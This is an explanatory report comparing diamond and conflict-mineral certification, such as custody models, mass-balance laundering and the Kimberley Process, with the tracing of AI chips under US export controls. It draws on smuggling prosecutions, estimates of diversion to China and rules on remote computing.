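# The Kimberley Process and conflict-mineral certification as models for tracing AI chips

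## What certificates of origin and custody records can prove

A certificate of origin is a signed statement, usually by a government, of where a shipment comes from. Since the early 2000s, governments and companies have used these certificates, along with records of who has handled the goods, to keep minerals that finance wars out of world trade. The best-known scheme is the Kimberley Process, which started in 2003. Its member governments certify that the rough diamonds they export have not financed rebel armies. Other schemes cover tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3T" metals) and gold ("3TG" for all four). They developed mainly around the mines of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups have funded themselves through the ore trade.

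Some researchers want to trace AI chips in a similar way. These are processors made for training or running large AI models, such as the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) that the American company Nvidia designs. The purpose of tracing is to help limit who may hold the chips. One country can impose export controls, as the United States does, and refuse to license sales to certain buyers or destinations. It then needs to know whether a chip has stayed with the buyer it approved. Several states can also agree to restrict the most powerful AI systems, and therefore the chips, on their own soil as well as abroad. Each state then needs to know that the others have no hidden stock, and it is unlikely to rely on a rival's assurance.

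### The signer's knowledge and motives

*The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (International Energy Agency and OECD, 2025) splits tracing into four questions: where an item originated, where it has travelled, who has handled it and what changes it has undergone. A certificate of origin covers only the first. The chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held the item, from its source to its present holder. Disputes over diamonds and gold are usually about origin, whereas disputes over chips, which come from a handful of factories, are usually about who holds them now.

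A certificate is testimony, so its reliability depends on what the signer knows and stands to gain. For example, an official in a capital city may certify a parcel of rough diamonds without having seen anyone dig them up. The official relies on a trader's invoice, which is based on a smaller trader's receipt, which is based on what a digger said at the river bank. Even an honest official can therefore sign a false certificate unknowingly. A less honest one may have taken a bribe, or may work for a ministry that taxes every exported parcel and does not want to turn any away. The IEA and OECD count overreliance on government controls among the Kimberley Process's weaknesses, because limited capacity, corruption and coercion can all undermine those controls.

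*Chain of custody* (2020), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a first-party check as one a supplier performs on itself, a second-party check as one performed by a customer or another interested user, and a third-party check as one performed by a body independent of both. ISO uses the word "certification" only for third-party statements. By that test, a government that certifies diamonds from mines it taxes or partly owns is a doubtful certifier because, although it is independent of the diggers, it has a stake in the revenue.

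Even with better record-keeping, the accuracy of a record still depends on the person who signs it. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that makes past entries hard to alter, but it does not ensure that they were true when entered. Numbered tags tie a document to a particular bag of ore, but a bribed official can give one mine's tags to another. Laboratory tests are harder to defeat with a bribe. Technicians can compare an ore's isotopes or trace elements with the known signature of a deposit, as a Brazilian government programme does for gold. However, smelting and concentrating alter the material, so for many minerals the test works only early in the supply chain. The OECD's *Understanding responsible business conduct and traceability* (2026) describes exceptions from an EU-funded project, which found that isotopic signatures of lithium and neodymium survived into processed goods, though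 so far only under laboratory conditions.

### Four custody models

Goods pass through traders, warehouses and factories on their way from the source to the final buyer, and at each stage someone has to decide whether certified and uncertified goods may mix. Four custody models are in common use, each with a different rule on mixing. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a guide for bodies that run sustainability standards, illustrates the models with invented tonnages, which are easiest to follow if the goods are cocoa.

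In the identity preserved model, suppose a certified farm sells 15 tonnes of cocoa. Every trader and processor keeps it apart from all other cocoa, certified or not, and under its own paperwork, so the chocolate maker can name the farm.

The segregated model allows certified goods to mix with each other, but not with uncertified goods. For example, a trader can store 10 tonnes of cocoa from one certified farm with 10 tonnes from another. All the cocoa in a bar made from those 20 tonnes comes from certified farms, but the maker may not know which ones.

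Mass balance does not require certified and uncertified product to be kept apart. Auditors check only that the quantities in and out agree over a set period, which seldom exceeds a year. In ISEAL's example, a factory takes in 160 tonnes of certified and 160 tonnes of uncertified product over four months, blends them and labels half its goods "sourced from certified farms". In the third month only 20 of the 80 tonnes delivered are certified, but the factory may still label half of that month's output because it had a surplus of certified product in the second month. When a company balances quantities across several sites, even goods from a site that receives no certified product can carry a label. One such factory in ISEAL's guide uses the same label as its sister plants, which reads "33% of our product is sourced from certified farms".

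Book-and-claim completely separates the certificate from the physical goods. For example, a certified farmer sells 30 tonnes of cocoa on the ordinary market with no label, and separately sells certificates for 30 tonnes on a trading platform. A chocolate maker buys the certificates and makes the claim, while another company gets the cocoa. Green electricity credits work the same way. ISEAL notes that book-and-claim is not strictly a custody model.

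(ISO counts five models, because it separates mass balance from controlled blending, in which the maker knows the certified share of each product.)

Goods can move down this list but never back up, because once a trader has mixed two lots, no later record can show which was which. This matters because the looser models are popular. *Critical Minerals Traceability for Energy and Economic Security* (Gagnon, Hegarty and Raboca, 2026) reports a survey of 82 companies in mineral supply chains, in which about 40% used mass balance and 28% identity preservation. The companies volunteered to answer, so the figures are a rough guide and may well make the industry look better than it is. Companies prefer the looser models mostly because of cost. Refineries blend material from many mines, and keeping each mine's ore apart requires separate storage and production runs that few customers will pay for.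 The OECD's *Conclusion and policy recommendations*, from the same 2026 study as its chapter on responsible conduct, advises governments to reserve identity preservation for the most security-sensitive materials, where looser methods have fallen short.

### Laundering through a mine's spare quota

Laundering means obtaining valid papers for goods of forbidden origin, usually by mixing them with legitimate goods. Mass balance makes this possible whenever a source's permitted quantity exceeds its actual production.

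A mine might be able to produce only 10 tonnes of tin ore a month but be registered with the mining ministry for 30, perhaps because an inspector overestimated the deposit or the owner paid for a higher figure. If a trader trucked in 20 tonnes each month from an armed group's mine across the border, workers could mix the two lots, and the registered mine could declare and sell all 30 tonnes.

| Tonnes per month | In fact | On paper |
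|---|---|---|
| Local ore | 10 | 30 |
| Foreign ore | 20 | 0 |
| Total sold | 30 | 30 |

An auditor who compares the site's sales with its declared output, and its declared output with its registration, finds that everything matches. Yet 240 of the 360 tonnes that leave the site each year are foreign, and all of them have the required papers. The amount that can be laundered is the registered quantity minus the true output. An exhausted mine that keeps its registration therefore provides the best cover, because the full 30 tonnes a month can be foreign.

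Reconciling more records further along the chain does not help much, because the false number is the first one recorded. Zambia runs a state system that compares companies' declared monthly production with customs documents and export declarations, and raises automatic alerts when they disagree. Such a check would catch a mine that declares 30 tonnes and exports 40, but not the mine in the example, because its declarations and exports agree.

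A stricter custody model does not solve the problem by itself either. Suppose officials tag every bag and buyers track each bag separately to the smelter. If officials issue tags according to registered capacity, the mine has 20 tonnes' worth of spare tags each month, and those tags go on the foreign ore. The custody record then gives a false origin for each of those bags, even though the rest of the record is accurate.

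Processing creates a similar gap. Ore loses weight as workers sort and concentrate it, so auditors need a conversion rate to compare what enters a plant with what leaves. If a plant turns 100 tonnes of ore into 60 tonnes of concentrate but the official rate allows 70, it can add 10 tonnes from elsewhere without exceeding the allowed amount.

Closing the gap requires a measurement that the mine's owner does not control. An inspector can arrive unannounced, look at the pit, count the diggers and weigh a day's output. Each visit costs money and requires an inspector whom the owner has not bribed, so the number and independence of a scheme's site visits are better evidence of its reliability than its rulebook.

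### Four ways a scheme fails

The laundering mine is one of four kinds of failure, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one often does nothing to fix the others.

Goods can bypass the scheme. For example, a smuggler can carry gold over a border without papers and sell it to a buyer who doesn't ask for any. The IEA and OECD found that price drives much of this smuggling in artisanal gold (gold from small, mostly informal diggings), and that illegal buyers pay more, and pay immediately, because they smuggle the metal onward and owe no tax. Legal supply chains cannot match these terms. Bypass is also hard to detect from inside a scheme, because its records can be flawless while covering a shrinking share of the trade. Only outside evidence reveals the smuggling, such as a neighbouring country exporting more gold than it mines.

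False entry launders forbidden goods by passing them through the scheme, so that they come out with real certificates. This is worse for a buyer than bypass, because a genuine certificate removes the suspicion that missing papers would raise.

The people responsible for verifying these records sometimes fail to do so. They may lack staff or money, have taken a bribe, or review documents in an office when the question can be settled only at the mine. Among companies that already had tracing systems, nearly half told the OECD that they collect the same information whatever the level of risk, and just 18% reported extra verification, such as field assessments and audits, for riskier sources. Under the guidance they are supposed to follow, these companies should scrutinize riskier sources more closely.

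Even with accurate records and diligent inspectors, a scheme can certify goods that its supporters would be ashamed to buy, because its rules may not cover the harm. A company may be able to trace ore to a particular mine without knowing how the people there live and work. ISO warns that a custody system alone gives a buyer no information about the conditions of production. A scheme's definitions can also exclude serious harm. The Kimberley Process defines a conflict diamond as a rough diamond that rebels or their allies use to finance war against a legitimate government, so the definition doesn't cover violence by that government's own soldiers. Similarly, a chip can be in the building listed in its papers while a company that could not lawfully buy it rents its computing power from abroad.

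More border patrols reduce smuggling that bypasses certification, but they don't stop a mine from passing off minerals from elsewhere as its own. Tamper-proof databases prevent anyone from altering entries, including false ones. Addressing a harm that the rules don't cover requires changing the rules, and member governments may have reasons to refuse.

### The case for conflict minerals as a precedent

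In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a package of controls that would let governments halt the training of AI systems above a chosen threshold of computing power. One of the controls would track the equipment and components used to make chips. They write that the tracing of 3TG minerals under the US Dodd-Frank Act "provides a useful precedent" for this, because it combines documentation, third-party audits and centralised registries across complex global supply chains.

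The comparison is attractive because both supply chains depend at some stage on a few companies, so inspectors could concentrate on those. A small number of smelters and refiners process most of the world's ore, and only a few firms make the most advanced chip-making machines.

The claim, however, concerns lithography machines, photomasks, process gases and the like, not finished chips. On the legal side, Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to report on 3TG from Congo and adjacent countries. The IEA and OECD explain that it gave companies a reason to trace minerals but did not order them to. The precedent is therefore a reporting duty, together with the mostly private programmes that grew up to help companies meet it.

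For finished chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues look to other models, including the tracking of pharmaceuticals, court evidence and satellites. They propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory and recording its later owners and locations in a central registry, an approach known in custody models as identity preservation. They also say chips are hard to track because manufacturers produce millions a year, the chips are easy to carry, and most of their uses are civilian and commercial.

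## AI chips today: export licences, end-user paperwork and smuggling

The United States controls exports of AI chips through licences and through what buyers and sellers declare about the end user, the organisation that will operate the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Sellers must find out who will use the chips and apply for a licence if one is required for that buyer or destination. After delivery, no routine record shows whether the chips stay where they are supposed to be, and the central registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose does not exist yet.

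That leaves room for diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two reasons why diversion is easy. Most AI chips that American companies sell abroad come from factories outside the United States, so American law enforcement has fewer chances to spot or stop a shipment. Chip designers also often don't sell directly to the end user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and a smuggler can divert it at any of those sales.

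### Who checks a chip on its way to the end user

| Step | Document | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and fabrication | Identity of the designer, classification of the chip | The factory |
| Server assembly and sale | Purchase order, end-user statement | The server maker's compliance staff |
| Distribution and resale | New purchase order, sometimes a new end-user statement | The distributor or reseller |
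| Export | Shipping papers, and a licence where the rules require one | Customs officers and BIS |
| Use | Inventory at the site | BIS in an end-use check, sometimes the seller |

American export controls cover foreign goods made with American technology, so they apply to chip factories abroad. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest maker of advanced chips, produced over 90% of the world's supply as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also repeats an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. To catch such companies, BIS tells factories to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed how factories can do so, depending on where the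 designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Companies such as Super Micro and Dell then build the chips into servers. Before a company sells a server for export, its compliance staff need to know who will operate it and where. The buyer provides this information in an end-user statement, which the staff can check against ownership records and government lists of restricted companies. Like a certificate of origin, the statement is testimony, in this case from the buyer, who wants the goods.

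Whether a sale of AI chips needs a licence depends on the destination and on who owns the buyer. Exports to China and Hong Kong need one. So do sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such applications, but since January 2026 it has considered exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include certifying that the United States has enough supply, having a third party in the United States test the chips, and putting safeguards on who can buy the chips or use them remotely.

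Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could generally buy the same chips without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. No official reviewed sales made without a licence in advance, so the main safeguard was the end-user statement, which often only the seller read.

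After delivery, a BIS officer can visit the site to see whether the chips are there. BIS also looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' voluntary disclosures. Feldgoise says these methods do catch smugglers, but that preventing all smuggling is impossible and the realistic aim is to disrupt large rings. He also thinks the system is struggling, which is why some members of Congress want the proposed Chip Security Act to require location checks on the chips themselves.

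Sellers sometimes inspect sites too. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much computing power smugglers have moved to China, lists a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

### Operation Gatekeeper

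In December 2025 the Justice Department disclosed an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

The amount that reached China was much smaller. Hao Global paid a North Carolina supplier $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to the local news outlet Covering Katy. Epoch AI puts the number of chips at 1,776.

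The first sale was between two American companies and crossed no border, so it needed no export licence, and the supplier's records of it could have been accurate. Hsu then sent the chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers and never applied for a licence. This is bypass, like carrying gold over a border without papers. The export check failed because an officer who reads a false description of the goods has no reason to ask for a licence.

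Prosecutors also charged the owner of a technology company in New York and the head of an IT services company in Virginia. They allege that the two men each conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Both men pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 the Justice Department alleged a much larger scheme in its announcement *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants are a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, who was also a board member and senior vice-president; a general manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reported that the manufacturer is Super Micro. The company said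 the indictment did not name it or its chief executive. The law presumes the defendants innocent.

According to prosecutors, the two insiders had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

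Most of the paperwork in this account was in order. A real company placed the orders, and the manufacturer delivered the servers to it. The crucial falsehood was about who would use them, and the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly produced documents and messages to support it. This case resembles the laundering mine more than Hsu's smuggling, because the servers passed the manufacturer's approval process.

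When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage site with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Prosecutors say that the broker and an associate later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it worked.

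Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cited press reports that smugglers who expected an inspection had passed off other equipment as the servers they had already sent to China. An inspector who only counts machines and reads their labels can therefore miss the substitution. Switching the machines on, or visiting unannounced, would make the deception harder.

The manufacturer also had a stake in the outcome of its own compliance review. Its compliance staff were reviewing billions of dollars of the company's sales, and one of the people vouching for the customer allegedly sat on the company's board.

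### What sellers say they can see

In July 2025 the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* described Chinese dealers openly advertising restricted chips on social media, with pictures showing the logos of Super Micro, Dell and Asus. All three companies said they strictly followed export controls, and Dell and Asus also said they took action against partners who did not. The newspaper found no suggestion that the companies knew of the advertising or the sales in China.

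A manufacturer can also argue that it cannot see what happens after a resale. This is a fair defence in a case like Hsu's, where the supplier sold to another American company and the smuggling began afterwards. The defence is weaker when the order is big enough for the seller to send inspectors, or when the seller's own executives arranged the deal.

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, shows how much a seller can learn by checking a customer's sites. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Mass balance, which compares what came in with what is there, can reveal a gap like this one of about 50,000 chips. The comparison does not show where the other chips went, and some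 may have been in storage or in transit.

Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Megaspeed said in November that it takes its duty to comply with export controls "extremely seriously", according to an Associated Press story, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

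Nvidia is not an independent auditor of its customers either. Jensen Huang has since returned to his post, but his reported relationship with a former Megaspeed executive has led lawmakers and states to ask whether Nvidia skirted the export rules (CBS News, *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*, 2026).

### How many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The source is probably Epoch AI, whose median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, in work related to its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but it counts H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's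 median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI compares its chip counts with ChinaTalk's and with an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). The brackets give 90% ranges.

| Chips smuggled into China | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
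| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Epoch AI estimates its total in two ways. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to a lawful buyer, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Super Micro case, for example, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

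Epoch AI then divides the number of chips in known cases by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents reached China in the known cases. If those cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. If they are a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they are four-fifths, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%, but nobody has measured the actual rate. The group chose this figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it estimates detection rates of 25% and 33%, reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This method gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

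Epoch AI's second method, taken mostly from CNAS, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the ranges are 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. If 75 dealers sold an average of 1,500 chips each, the total would be 112,500 chips. Epoch AI then scales the total up because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Under its median assumption that dealers handle 82% of the trade, 112,500 becomes about 137,000.

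Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips. Among the listings that gave stock figures, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. The total implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same goods.

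Epoch AI's dealer-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Several cases appear in both, and the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale may include some from the Super Micro case. The first estimate also depends heavily on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which account for about 90% of the alleged total. No court has ruled on either case.

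Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum for the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI is more careful and says its tally of allegations is neither a floor nor a ceiling, though it considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence is enough to show that large-scale smuggling has taken place, but not whether enforcement has found most of the chips or only a small part of them. A government that wanted to rely on the paperwork would need to know which.

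### Transshipment through Southeast Asia

A transshipment country is one that goods pass through on the way to their real destination. Hsu used Singapore and Malaysia, and the buyer in the Super Micro indictment was in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

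These countries suit smugglers because they have plenty of legitimate trade. Malaysia has real data centres that need thousands of chips, so an order from there looks normal to a seller. Until recently, most such orders also needed no export licence. Once the chips have arrived, local customs officers are best placed to notice them leaving, but they enforce their own country's laws.

Singapore and Malaysia have both taken some action. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. That July, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. The requirement gives Malaysian officers grounds to seize chips that leave without a permit, but smugglers can evade it by mislabelling crates, just as they can evade American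 licensing.

The United States has moved its own check earlier. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary judged these five countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

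With the change, an official as well as the seller reviews the sale before the chips leave. The official still has to judge the buyer largely from documents, and the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly had convincing ones. Smugglers can also move to a country not on the list.

### Renting chips that never cross a border

Epoch AI's totals leave out chips in third countries that Chinese customers use over the internet. When it published its estimate in April 2026, American rules generally allowed such remote use, subject to limits on certain uses and to sanctions screening. A Chinese company that could not import certain chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

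The rule of 19 November also covers these rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

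"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres would therefore seem to stay below the threshold at each one.

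The rule also applies when the use changes after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence first, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were lawful, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

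Enforcing all this requires different records from those used to catch smugglers. An inspector can confirm that every chip is in its rack without learning who is using it. The data centre's operator knows which customers have accounts and how much computing power they rent, but a customer may be a shell company with a hidden Chinese owner. Johnson reports that BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The exporter, which may be several sales away from the data centre, is liable for what it knew at the time of the transaction, and it usually has to take the operator's word for who the customers are.

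## The Kimberley Process: how rough diamonds are certified

Under the Kimberley Process, the government of the exporting country certifies each shipment of rough diamonds, and the importing country turns away any shipment that lacks a certificate. American chip controls leave the equivalent job mostly to exporters, who are expected to find out who their customers are.

Governments set up the scheme because rebels were paying for wars with diamonds. *The Truth About Diamonds* (2006), a briefing by the British campaign group Global Witness, reports that the rebel movement UNITA controlled 60–70% of Angola's diamond production. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) mined up to $125 million worth of diamonds a year. Diamonds left and weapons arrived through Liberia, whose president, Charles Taylor, backed the RUF. Most of these diamonds lay in river gravel, where diggers could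 reach them with simple tools. They were also easy for smugglers to hide.

In 1998 the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and in 2000 it imposed a similar ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) explain in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* that the bans were ineffective because rebels could smuggle their stones into neighbouring countries, which did not require certificates of origin.

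Robert Fowler, a Canadian ambassador, chaired the UN Security Council's sanctions committee on Angola. A ten-person panel of experts had spent months investigating who was breaking the sanctions, and Fowler would present its findings in March 2000 (Human Rights Watch, 2000). In the *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), known as the "Fowler Report", the panel accused the sitting presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo of accepting diamonds, according to the article *5% of the world diamond supply is smuggled out of Angola* in the trade magazine JCK. In April the Council welcomed a proposal for experts to meet and devise controls on diamonds from their point of origin (United Nations, 2000).

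South Africa, Botswana and Namibia, which had a legitimate trade to protect, called a first meeting in the South African mining town of Kimberley that May. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners then negotiated for more than two years. Ministers adopted the certification scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it formally began on 1 January 2003. Each government must write the rules into its own law because the scheme is not a treaty. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as a single participant, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

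### A parcel's journey

The EU adopted the scheme's rules in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002), which reproduces the scheme's core document. An invented shipment shows how the rules work.

Suppose an exporter in Sierra Leone wants to send 500 carats (100 grams) of rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. The exporter submits the stones to the government's exporting authority, which issues a forgery-resistant certificate. The certificate lists a unique number, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight and dollar value of the stones, the number of parcels, and the dates of issue and expiry. It must also name the country of origin, because all the stones come from one country. The diamonds then travel in a tamper-resistant container.

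In Antwerp, the importing authority checks for a valid certificate and sends a confirmation back to Sierra Leone with the certificate number, the weight and the number of parcels. If the confirmation shows 700 carats, someone may have added stones on the way. If no confirmation arrives, the parcel may have gone somewhere else. The core document recommends, but does not require, that importing officials open the container and compare the stones with the certificate.

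Even the United States, a rich country with a working customs service, neglected these checks. GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006), an audit for the US Congress, found that American officials did not regularly inspect incoming or outgoing parcels. The government relied on importers to confirm that shipments had arrived, and no agency tracked whether importers did so. In 2004 and 2005 the United States failed to confirm the arrival of most shipments from Canada, Belgium, Israel and the United Kingdom.

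Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. On paper, this closes the gap that had undermined the bans on diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone, because neighbouring countries now need their own certificates to sell to the main markets. The rule also gives governments a strong reason to join. A shipment may pass through any country as long as it stays sealed.

The rules are much looser about what happens before a parcel reaches the export office. Each government has to set up internal controls "designed to eliminate the presence of conflict diamonds" from its trade, but decides for itself what they should be. An annex recommends, but does not require, licensing every mine, digger and dealer, making dealers keep five years of sales records, and routing cash purchases through banks.

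### Statistics, reviews and consensus

Participants publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months, partly so that others can spot anomalies. According to the Kimberley Process's *Annual Global Summary* (2026), miners produced 98.8 million carats in 2025, worth $9.2 billion, while participants exported 264.1 million carats under 30,583 certificates. Exports are more than two and a half times production because the same stone can be exported several times before it is cut, and the total includes each export.

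Recorded imports were 263.6 million carats, about 470,000 fewer than exports. The gap is less than 0.2% of the trade, and shipments still in transit at the end of the year could explain it. But it could also include enough smuggled diamonds to matter to a small armed group.

The scheme started with no regular way to check how countries applied the rules. In October 2003 participants added voluntary peer review, in which officials from other governments and people from industry and campaign groups visit a country and report on its controls. The core document also allows a special review mission when there are "credible indications of significant non-compliance". The country under suspicion must consent to the mission and to its size, membership and terms of reference.

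Participating governments decide everything by consensus. Industry and campaign groups attend as observers but have no vote. If governments cannot agree, the chair holds consultations, but they cannot resort to a majority vote. One government can therefore block a change to the rules, or even the choice of a chair. *Kimberley Process Finally Secures 2026 Chair*, from the diamond trade news service Rapaport, reports that participants failed to agree on a chair for 2026 at their annual meeting and that India eventually took the job.

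Participants do agree on administrative matters. In New Delhi in December 2026, they agreed on funding for the scheme's secretariat and on Armenia as the next vice-chair. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reported that they again failed to agree on a broader definition of conflict diamonds.

### The Republic of Congo's impossible exports

The published figures can show that a country is selling more diamonds than it could have, because its exports over any period cannot exceed the sum of its production, its imports and what it takes out of stock. In the figures for the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, exports far exceeded this limit.

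The Republic of Congo joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 because it had passed the necessary regulations. Global Witness pointed out that the membership criteria covered only rules on paper, and that nobody had assessed whether officials enforced them. The country was then exporting a reported 5.2 million carats a year. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put its production at about 50,000 carats, roughly a hundredth of that.

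A review mission led by South Africa visited from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. Balint-Kurti (2004), in *Congo Suspended From World*, reported its confidential findings for the Associated Press. The mission concluded that virtually all the exported diamonds had come from surrounding countries. Officials had sent them through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid the stricter controls in Antwerp. The declared value was also suspicious, averaging 98 cents a carat in Switzerland against a market average of $75.90. At those prices, exporters could declare a million carats at $980,000 and sell them for about $76 million.

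On 9 July 2004 the scheme's Canadian chair removed the Republic of Congo from the list of participants. The country denied the allegations and called its removal "arbitrary", but within weeks its mines minister said it had suspended all diamond exports (Golan, 2004, *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports*).

The Republic of Congo case is the scheme's clearest success, and it required people to visit the country and ask questions as well as compare trade figures. A mismatch in the figures is a reason to investigate, but it can result from poor record-keeping. In 2003 the United States, which mines no diamonds, reported exporting almost 3 million carats more than it imported. By 2005 better data collection had cut the excess to under 300,000 carats, so much of the original discrepancy was probably due to bookkeeping errors.

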